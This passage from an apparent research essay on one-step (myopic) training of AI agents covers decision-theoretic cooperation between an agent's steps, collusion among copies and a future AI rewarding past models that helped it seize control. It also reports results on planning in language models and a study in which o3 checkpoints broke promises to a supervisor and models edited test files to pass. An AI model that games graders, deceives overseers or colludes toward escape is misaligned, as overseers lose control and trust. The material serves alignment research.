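Counting approval once, at the end of the window, can remove the inconsistency. Suppose the agent counts two rewards and then adds V, the value of continuing optimally from the state it has reached:

r₁ + r₂ + V(state after step 2).

If V is accurate, this is the total for the whole episode. In the example with two paths, the upper path is now worth −9 + 100 = 91 and the lower one 9 − 100 = −91, so the two-step agent chooses correctly. When the window moves forward, the agent counts r₃ directly instead of as part of the estimate, but gives it the same weight. At every step, the agent therefore ranks the ways of finishing by the same total, and its relative weights on the remaining steps don't change.

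The agent with the growing reward and a deadline at step 10 would also behave consistently. At step 1, it would compare ½ now, ⅔ at the next step and an estimated 10/11 beyond the window. It would wait, and so would every self until the last. Without a deadline or discounting, no estimate can help, because waiting one more step always leads to a larger reward and there is no best plan for the selves to agree on.

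The estimate can give the value of letting a reference policy take over after the window, and that policy need not be optimal. The agent may then change its plan as the window moves, because each move makes the assumed takeover later. But the new plan can always include what the reference policy would have done at the added step, so by a single fixed measure it is never worse than the old one. The agent therefore does at least as well as the reference policy.

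With discounting, a longer window also makes the agent less dependent on the estimate. If γ = 0.9 and the window is ten steps, an error in the estimate has about 35% of its full effect on the agent's choice. This helps when the recorded rewards are reliable and the approver is not, but it hurts when the recorded rewards are misleading, because it replaces the approver's judgement with more of those rewards.

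For the selves to agree, the estimate must also value later steps the same way as the rewards inside the window. MONA breaks this condition by design, because its approver judges the future by what people want. In Camera Dropbox, the approver counts a second box as a loss of 1, but it adds 1 to the recorded reward. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the second box until it comes within the window, and then has a reason to push it in.

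Under one-step training, this reversal can happen only at the final push, and by then good approval will usually have led the agent elsewhere. With a longer window, the reversal happens earlier, when the agent may still have time to block the camera. A designer who lengthens the window can keep the agent's selves in agreement by having the approver predict the recorded rewards, but then the approver would also approve the hack.

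## Cooperation between steps that are rewarded separately

One-step training scores each step separately, so the agent at one step gains nothing directly by helping the agent at the next. But the same network runs at every step, and decision-makers who think alike may have reasons to cooperate even if each cares only about itself. Such cooperation could stop the agent from doing damage at an early step that affects later ones, but it could also bring back the multi-step hacks that one-step training doesn't reward.

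### A button that harms the next self

The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical agent that can press a button at every step. Pressing it adds 1 to the agent's score for that step and subtracts 10 from its score for the next. The scores over four steps are as follows:

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All press | 1 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −26 |
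| Only self 2 refrains | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 | −17 |
| None press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each self gains 1 by pressing, whatever the other selves do, so one-step training teaches the agent to press. But if they all press, every self after the first scores 9 less than if none did. The first self does better when everyone presses, because nobody acted before it. The later selves are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did.

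The essay is about how to build agents that reliably press the button. Refraining is a warning sign because an agent that deceives its trainers also gives up reward now for more later. In the postage program, the right choice varies. Copying the postal rates into every test resembles pressing the button. Writing thin tests resembles refraining, because it lowers the present score to raise the next one. Selves that helped one another would avoid copying the rates, but they would also write thin tests.

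### Reasoning from similarity

If a self could bargain with its predecessor, it would agree to refrain provided the predecessor had too, giving up 1 to save 10. It may not need to bargain, because the predecessor ran on the same network and faced the same choice. If this self decides to refrain, the predecessor probably did too. The essay calls this reasoning *superrationality*.

Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this self presses, and q the probability that it pressed if this self refrains. Then pressing has an expected score of 1 − 10p and refraining has one of −10q, so refraining looks better whenever

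p − q > 0.1.

For perfect copies, p is 1 and q is 0, and refraining looks better by 9. Refraining still looks better when the connection is weak. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, refraining is worth −4 and pressing is worth −5.

This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes. Pressing now can't change what the predecessor did, so a causal agent uses the same probability in both cases and presses. The two theories disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, while causal decision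 theory recommends taking both.

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2021) argues that approval involves two decision theories, the agent's and the approver's. Suppose an approver scores each action by how well he expects the present self to do, without looking at any results. If he reasons causally, he gives pressing 1 point more than refraining. If he reasons evidentially and takes the selves to be perfect copies, he gives pressing 9 points fewer than refraining. The agent takes the action with the higher score, so the approver's theory determines the choice. But if the trainers record the points each self actually receives, the agent has to work out how its choice relates to those points, and its own theory determines the choice. An approver who cares about the whole project needs neither kind of reasoning about the present self's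 points, since he can subtract the 10 points that the next self loses if the present one presses.

One weakness of the argument from similarity in a software project is that the coding self can open the test files and see what its predecessor did. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about its predecessor's choice, so p equals q and even an evidential agent presses. The argument works only for choices that later selves can't observe.

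Second, a self that knows it is the first has no predecessor and gains nothing by refraining. If the second self knows this, it expects the first to have pressed regardless, so it presses too, and so on for each later self. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) illustrates the first self's position with an agent that collects stamps and is rewarded each day for that day's stamps. Its first self might still help the next day's self if it thought there could have been earlier selves. In the button example, a self that can't tell which of the four steps it is at has a three-in-four chance of having a predecessor. If the selves are perfect copies, pressing is then worth 1 − 7.5 = −6.5 to an evidential agent, compared with 0 for refraining.

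### Not knowing which step it is

A causal agent may also refrain from pressing because it is uncertain which step it is on. In another version of the example in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing takes 10 points off the score of every self after step 1,000, including the self that presses if it is past that step. A self that puts probability x on being past step 1,000 expects to gain 1 point and lose 10x points by pressing. It therefore refrains if x is above 10%, even though it cares only about its own score.

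In the original example, this kind of uncertainty doesn't help a causal agent, because pressing harms only the next self, whichever step the agent is at.

The essay gives a similar result for two players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rules swap their actions, so that each gets the reward for the other's intended action. If only one defects, each then expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, because it gives 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if the other defects.

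An agent writing tests can usually tell that it is not at the release step. It may be much less sure whether it is in training or in real use. According to the essay, an agent that is unsure of this might behave deceptively in training to gain something in real use.

Designers can use the same uncertainty to their advantage. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an agent that takes N tests before a real task and can't remember earlier tests or tell them from the real thing. To see why this could work, suppose in a simple case that the designers reject the agent if it misbehaves in any test. Because every task looks the same to the agent, it must misbehave with the same probability p in each. The probability that it passes every test and then misbehaves in the real task is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 25% with one test and about 4% with nine.

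*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that never cooperate with copies of themselves and never consider which step they might be at. Causal decision theory ensures the first property and perhaps the second. One concern raised in the essay is that a causal agent would modify itself to cooperate, because cooperative agents earn more reward. This concern is smaller for an agent that values only the reward from its current step, since most of the benefit of the change would come later.

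### Scores that a later self assigns

A later self might also gain control over an earlier self's score. Christiano raised this possibility for Arthur, the approval-directed agent in his proposal. If Hugh, the human overseer, can rate a step after it is over, Arthur may predict that a future Arthur will escape human control and assign the rating instead. To score well by that rating, Arthur should now do whatever helps the escape, which makes the prediction come true. If Arthur expects Hugh to stay in charge, Arthur has no such reason to help an escape.

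A smaller case with invented numbers shows why the prediction matters so much. Arthur can either leave Hugh alone or manipulate him.

| | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Manipulate him | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive compares 0.9 with 1.0 and manipulates Hugh. Arthur instead considers how Hugh would rate each action, including the one Arthur doesn't take, so he compares the two actions within a column. He doesn't know which column will apply, because that depends on his own choice. If he thinks there is a probability P that he will manipulate Hugh, leaving Hugh alone has an expected rating of 0.9 − 0.7P, and manipulating him has one of 0.1 + 0.9P. Manipulation looks better if P is above ½. Arthur therefore takes whichever action he is sure he will take.

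Christiano thought this was less dangerous than an agent that always gains by manipulation, and that designers could work around it. They can make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and have Hugh judge each action as if it had not been taken. For the software agent, trainers could also apply the test-writing score before the coding begins, so that nothing the release self later did to the records could affect how training reinforced the tests.

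*Recursive forecasting* (Arun and Alex, 2026) proposes deliberately scoring a model's answers against those of its later selves, to get good long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. To forecast an election on 7 November, they would ask the model in August what it will predict in September, in September what it will predict in October, and in October who will win. Each answer is scored on how well it matches the next, and the last is scored against the election result. In October the model does best by forecasting the result, so in September it does best by predicting that forecast, and in August by predicting its September answer.

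The method depends on the final result. Without it, the selves could all answer "50%" and score perfectly, which is one of many equilibria. If other AI systems were likely to control the rewards by November, the October self would give the answer those systems would reward, and the earlier selves would predict that answer. Arun and Alex also see some risk that the model would collude with its later selves to make rewards easier to get, though they think the model would find this hard to arrange just by answering the same question repeatedly.

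### An early experiment with simple learners

Cooperation between steps can also emerge without reasoning about similar selves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward at the current step by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1.

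| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so that only immediate reward counted. They therefore wanted the agent to defect and counted it as a failure if it mostly cooperated.

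Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always defected. REINFORCE draws each action at random from the current policy, so the agent sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after the same previous action. This separates the present action's effect from the previous one's, so training favours defection, as causal decision theory recommends.

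The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. The replacement step compares whole agents, and a steady cooperator's latest reward is higher than a steady defector's.

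Some agents learned to cooperate without any such competition. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs with γ = 0, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent acted randomly 10% of the time and otherwise tended to repeat itself, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after it had already cooperated. Cooperation earns an average of −0.05 while the agent mainly cooperates, and defection earns −0.45 while it mainly defects. Krueger and colleagues say the agent behaves as if it reasoned that, since it is cooperating now, it probably cooperated last time too. This resembles evidential reasoning, but the agent only averages its rewards.

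Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. If an agent cooperates, another agent receives the benefit, so cooperators no longer look better than defectors when the method compares them. For the postage program, this would mean giving the code to a different learner from the one that wrote the tests. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and replacement after every step.

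Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation, in which a system recommended news articles to users. Reading an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests and drove some types of user away faster, and context swapping failed to prevent this.

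The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a policy with a single adjustable number, so the mechanism is easy to see, but we can't infer much from it about how a language model would reason. The experiment does show that setting γ to zero is not always enough to make training one-step in practice.

### Distant incentives

Language models can think about who might reward them, so they could respond to incentives that simple learners would never notice. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In February 2026, Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published an essay asking whether such models will respond to distant incentives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could use such incentives to influence a model without getting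 into the developer's systems. For example, a future AI that had taken control might reward past models that had helped it. A model that expected this would have a reason to help now, much as Arthur would have a reason to help the future Arthur.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a model that cares only about the score for its current action, the motive that one-step training favours most directly. Such a model could hardly seize control in a single action, but it could do so over several actions if, once it controlled the scores, it rewarded the earlier actions that had helped.

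It isn't obvious that separately rewarded steps would cooperate. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem, in which a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if he expects payment once they reach town. A hitchhiker who is a causal decision-maker has no reason to pay once in town, so a driver who can predict this leaves them in the desert. Redwood Research notes that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents that don't pay. But an agent that already controls the scores gives up almost nothing by rewarding earlier actions, so even a slight concern for them would be enough to make it do so.

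Cooperation also faces a free-rider problem. If every action receives the top score after a takeover, the model has an incentive at each step to leave the risky work to other steps. Once in control at the final steps, the model could instead reward actions for their contributions, but it might judge those contributions badly. Redwood Research still considers collusion quite plausible.

The same question arises when the approver is a copy of the agent. A reward-seeking copy has little reason to cover up the agent's misbehaviour, because doing so risks its own score and gains it nothing. That could change if the agent can convincingly promise a later reward, or if the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, since the copy would then not expect a reward for reporting it.

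### Selection among actions and among policies

Whether training encourages this kind of cooperation depends on whether it compares single actions or whole policies. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that methods like REINFORCE teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and not to repay the driver, while selection among whole policies may teach them to collude. In the button example, pressing earns each self 1 more than not pressing, so comparing actions favors it, but four selves who always press earn −26 in total, compared with 0 for four who never press.

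*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) applies the argument to language models, examining whether a reward-seeking model will pursue only reward in its current episode or also reward for other copies and later episodes. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. Each step in one-step training is therefore a separate episode, so the argument applies there too.

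Suppose several copies of a model work on the same program and each receives a score for its own part. A copy that spends time helping another lowers its own score, so training discourages it from helping. Similarly, if trainers ask a model to confess afterwards to any cheating and score the confession separately, a model that keeps quiet to protect its earlier self scores badly, so training discourages it from keeping quiet.

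The pressure is weak if such choices rarely come up in training. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, developers currently seldom make episodes affect one another, though this may change as they train more models to work in teams. If a model responds to a promise of reward from a future AI, that may never reduce its reward during training, in which case training does not discourage the response. *Non-myopia stories* adds that training can't discourage cooperation that happens after training ends.

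A model may also help its other copies without reasoning about decision theory, because it thinks of them as itself. Most of what models read refers to an AI by a single name rather than as many separate copies, and developers train models to have a consistent character. A model that cares about all its copies could learn to hide this during training to avoid being changed. For near-future reward-seeking models, the essay gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care about other episodes and hide it, and 20% that they care about other episodes without hiding it.

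Developers also select among whole policies when they compare finished models and keep the best one. *Non-myopia stories* treats this as a weak form of the competition in population-based training, and leaves open whether it is strong enough to produce cooperation across episodes. The risk seems greatest when developers choose between models by their total score on long projects, because a model whose steps cooperate on a hack would score higher even if each step was trained only on its own approval. Developers could reduce this risk by judging finished projects with checks that were not used in training. Redwood Research also suggests favouring models that respond only to incentives from their developers, which would protect against outsiders' promises but not against cooperation to earn the developers' own rewards.

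## Whether agents trained one step at a time still plan ahead

The agent's selves can cooperate by reasoning only if each can think about the others. One-step training doesn't prevent this, because it determines which scores reinforce an action, but not how the network predicts what will score well or what goals it develops. An agent whose approver looks far ahead may learn to do the same.

An agent can plan ahead without having a goal that extends past the present step. It might write thorough tests because it foresees what the reviewer will think about the release, yet want only the score for the tests. An agent that wanted a popular release for its own sake might write the same tests. The two would behave differently only when these aims conflict, because only the second would accept a lower score for the tests to get a better release.

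### Ngo's argument

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training makes the approver's job much harder without a clear gain in safety. His argument about planning runs as follows:

1. To train an agent that does well at long tasks, the approver has to score each action by its long-term consequences.
2. Thinking about those consequences helps the agent find the actions that score well.
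3. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the same thinking, because it helps the agent find the actions that lead to later reward.
4. One-step training may therefore produce agents that make long-term plans, including dangerous ones, for the same reasons as ordinary training.

Ngo supported the third point with an equivalence. Suppose one agent learns from a reward function R over whole episodes, and another learns by one-step training on the value of each action under optimal continuation. Both have to estimate the same quantity to choose well. The equivalence also works in reverse. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, it is the optimal action value for the reward

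R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

In the earlier polishing example, finishing the postage program scored 1.0 and polishing it scored 0.9, with γ = 0.9. Finishing ends the episode, so its reward is 1.0. After polishing, the best available score is still 1.0, so the reward for polishing is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0. An agent trained on whole episodes with these true rewards would also finish at once.

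The equivalence shows that the two kinds of training favour the same actions, but it does not show that either produces planning. The agent could learn that thorough tests score well without forecasting a release, since the approver has already done that. Habits learned this way are likely to fail in unfamiliar projects, where an agent that can predict consequences would have an advantage.

Ngo acknowledged an exception for agents that can interfere with their own training. In that case an ordinary agent, unlike a one-step agent, has a reason to seek out situations where it can raise its later scores. He thought this mattered little in practice, because an agent would be very unlikely to discover such interference by chance. An agent that interfered would already have intended to, so training would need to prevent that intention from forming.

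Ngo also doubted that one-step training protects the approver from manipulation. In his example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the paragraphs together amount to propaganda for AI. The approver scores the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it sways the approver to give a higher score, which reinforces the plan. Ngo argued that a prediction too vague to sway the approver would also be too vague for the approver to reward useful plans that depend on details, such as making particular nuts and bolts months before they go into a rocket.

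### Replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that one-step training probably doesn't produce agents that think only one step ahead. He still defended this kind of training because he expected people's mistakes to be less dangerous when they score actions than when they write reward functions. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points by going round in circles. A person watching would not have kept approving the turns.

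Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the approver scores actions by how many berries they will lead to, the agent learns to acquire whatever power helps it collect berries, just as it would if it were rewarded for the berries themselves. Shah answered that the approver would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo responded that someone watching an ordinary agent that closely could penalise the same behaviour.

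The earlier bound of 2εT on the loss from inaccurate approval over T steps doesn't settle this, because it also holds for ordinary training if each reward is wrong by at most ε. The total for any plan is then wrong by at most εT. Shah's claim must therefore rest on the kinds of mistakes people make. A person who scores actions can use everything they know about acceptable behaviour, whereas a short formula for reward leaves most of it out. That advantage shrinks if an automatic rule gives the approval.

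Shah and Ngo traced much of their disagreement to whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they often do, for example when they reject killing one person to provide organs for five others. He also expected approvers, helped by other AI systems, to be more capable than the agents they score. Ngo thought that training an agent to find new strategies would force the approver back to predicting outcomes, and that the approver might as well look at the actual outcomes instead.

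Another reply was that Ngo's equivalence holds even for approval scores drawn at random. Those scores are the optimal action values for some reward function, but nobody would expect an agent that follows them to seek power. Alex Turner, who studies power-seeking in AI, added that a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals to fit together. Ngo answered that the approvals are not separate if the approver judges every action by whether it leads to the same outcome.

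Evan Hubinger, who works on deceptive AI, cared more about how an agent thinks than about how many rewards its training adds together. He hoped for an agent that tries only to give the answer its overseer, a person with many AI assistants, would give. Training would judge the agent's answer by its distance from the overseer's answer and not by its effects, so the agent would gain nothing by manipulating the overseer.

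Ngo accepted that his manipulation argument did not apply to this scheme, but he doubted that the scheme would produce competitive agents. Another difficulty is that if the overseer is pursuing a goal, an agent could match its answers by pursuing that goal itself. The distance measure does not obviously favour an agent that only wants to match. Abram Demski also pointed out that an agent that imitates a far-sighted planner one step at a time may differ little from the planner.

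Few in this exchange thought one-step training alone would make an agent think one step at a time. In later experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, one-step agents avoided multi-step hacks. These results don't contradict that view, because the experiments measured the agents' behavior rather than their predictions or goals.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models provide a test of whether step-by-step scoring can produce planning. Developers first train them on existing text divided into *tokens*, or word fragments. At each position the model predicts the next token, and its *loss* is higher when it gave the actual next token a lower probability. The model's predictions do not change the text, so it can't steer the text towards tokens that are easier to predict.

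A language model trained to predict one token at a time can still prepare for later tokens. While processing a token, it produces internal values called *activations*, which it can use again at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current prediction. *Breadcrumbs* are activations that help the current prediction and also happen to help later.

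To distinguish them, they used what they called *myopic training*, in which the loss at one position cannot adjust the activations at earlier positions. A model trained this way can use whatever was computed at earlier positions, but training never adjusts those computations to help later positions.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads a sequence of random numbers. At each position, with probability p, it has to add up a complicated function of each of the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it repeats the current number. A small network can't compute the function ten times at once, so it does better by computing it for each number on arrival and storing the result. Ordinary models learned to do this even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance the model will never need a given result. Their error, adjusted for p, was 0.096, compared with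 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, in several ways.

| Training | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model got 94% of the benefit of access to earlier positions, so most of what the ordinary model used from those positions was breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the present prediction. They trained a second model to focus only on the next token while it read activations from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparation raised the ordinary model's loss at the present position by only about 0.02.

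In tests of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training reduced performance more in larger models. The models had already had ordinary training, so the results show how well a model does once it is no longer rewarded for preparing for later steps, not what it would have learned with myopic training from scratch.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Later researchers looked for plans inside the models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers used a second, more interpretable network to break the model's activations into recognisable features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

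When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the plan had also shaped the middle of the line. They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

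Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other. They then added that difference to the activations at one token near the end of a new first line.

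In most models, steering towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish the second line. Although nothing indicated that the line came from a poem, the model supplied a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, because the earlier words had made that ending more natural. Steering a model towards a different answer to a question similarly changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

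Some of these models had only been trained to predict text, so this kind of planning doesn't depend on later training with rewards. It was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

It is less clear how far ahead models plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To count something as planning, they required evidence that a model's representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text before it. Larger models were better at choosing "an" in preparation for "accountant". On couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The distance also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models prepared mainly for the next few tokens when generating text from a formal grammar, but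 for much later tokens when finding a path. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the location of a plan inside a network varies with the network's size and architecture.

These findings support Ngo's second point. People who write couplets choose rhymes in advance, so a model that guesses the rhyme can better predict the words before it. Similarly, an agent that guesses what a far-sighted approver has in mind can better predict his scores. But planning a rhyme is weak evidence of a long-range goal. The model may represent "rabbit" only because that helps it choose the next word, and in Wu and colleagues' test, models gave up very little on the present token to do better on later ones.

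### How later losses reach earlier steps

Training on text isn't one-step training in the strict sense, even though each position has its own loss. The ordinary procedure adds up the losses and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate three routes by which this can shape the activations at one position:

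- The loss for the very next token adjusts them directly.
- The losses for later tokens adjust them because later positions consult them. This is pre-caching.
- Losses adjust weights used at other positions, and because every position uses the same weights, this changes the activations here too. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*.

Myopic training removes only pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing as well, Rofin and colleagues used separate weights for the earlier and later parts of a sequence. In two artificial tasks, networks trained with both restrictions were worst at representing information that mattered only later.

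In the board game Othello, some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so tracking them doesn't help a network predict those moves. A network trained on this task still tracked them, though less well than the squares that mattered. Circuit sharing contributed most to this tracking, because the weights that had learned to track squares at positions where they mattered also tracked them everywhere else. Pre-caching contributed a little, and the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero.

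The same could happen in a software agent. Suppose trainers score the tests and the code separately, and the code's score never reinforces the choice of tests. When the agent writes the code, it reads its own tests, and training may adjust how the network processes them so that the code scores better. The network uses the same weights to write the tests, so it may already be working out at that point how it will write the code. Training still doesn't reward the agent for choosing tests that raise the code's score, so Farquhar and colleagues' result about incentives holds. But the agent would have the knowledge it needs to choose such tests if something else led it to.

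Trainers could prevent this by using a separate network for each step. But then nothing learned at one step would help at another, and they would lose what makes a general model useful.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Knowing that an agent predicts later steps doesn't tell us what goal it is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for one possible goal, a high score from the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, collaborated on the study. A model pursuing a high score and one pursuing what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed.

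The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards as if it were fact. The documents never showed a model acting on this information. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim or may recognise a test.

They also had to rule out another explanation. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes users like it too. So they trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

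(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when users prefer it).

The gap is positive if a model favors the grader and negative if it favors users. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and used three style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. When they set the grader against users on short programming tasks, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points. The method identified the right party in most tests, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader to begin with.

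They then tested models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by any means, and that had learned to edit the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. These models are also evidence against Ngo's assumption that agents are unlikely to discover ways to interfere with their scoring, although editing a test file is much easier than altering the training program.

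### What reinforcement learning did to o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

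The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
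| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

The increase was less certain on some coding tasks, including the more realistic ones. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models may recall the invented documents less often in complex settings. They had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

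The study did not compare one-step training with ordinary training, so it can't show which produces more reward-seeking. One-step training would probably encourage it too, since an agent that predicts its approver's judgement scores well under either method. The gap also doesn't measure how far ahead a model seeks reward, because a model that seeks only the score for its present action could have the same gap as one that pleases the grader now to gain influence later.

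Experimenters could adapt the method to measure this by training two copies of an agent on documents that agree about how the grader scores the tests but disagree about which kind of tests will earn the code a higher score. If the agent optimizes only for its score on the current step, both copies should write the same tests. If they wrote different tests, the agent would be planning beyond that step.

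### Keeping to a goal over a long task

An agent might also fail to pursue any goal steadily. Researchers call a gradual departure from the assigned goal *goal drift*, and it can happen without any conflict between an agent's selves. For example, if an agent has a 99% chance of remembering an instruction at each step and never recovers it once lost, it has about a 37% chance of still remembering it after 100 steps.

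A reward-seeking agent could also drift when its setting changes. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting. A model might try to satisfy the user in conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training, and over a long project it may do both. If it agrees on a careful design with the user and later comes across a file of automatic tests, it may start working to pass the tests instead of following the design.

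This behavior is time-inconsistent only if the agent would have objected to it when it agreed on the design. An agent that had always intended to satisfy any grader it found would be carrying out its original plan.

To find out whether step approval makes agents more or less steady, experimenters need to change only that. Comparisons of step scores with final rewards often change both what the scores measure and how many later scores reinforce an action. Gao and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems added a new source of scores, so they show whether those scores were useful, not what one-step training does. Farquhar and colleagues isolated the effect of one-step training, but their two-step language-model tasks were too short to reveal goal drift.

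An agent that breaks a promise during a long task may be following an earlier plan rather than drifting. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late o3 checkpoint planned to promise not to use the editing tool and then use it anyway, and a later step carried out that plan.

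## Whether commitment devices matter

The late o3 checkpoint kept to its earlier plan even though nothing bound it to do so. An agent that will later want something different may need a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less appealing. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without going to them. Someone who promises a friend to save for retirement makes spending the money less appealing, because it would mean breaking the promise.

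Economists since Strotz have expected people who foresee their own inconsistency to want commitment devices. But few people pay for them, and one-step training gives an agent no incentive of its own to use one. Whether commitment helps step-by-step approval therefore depends mostly on the approver.

### What it is worth to bind a later self

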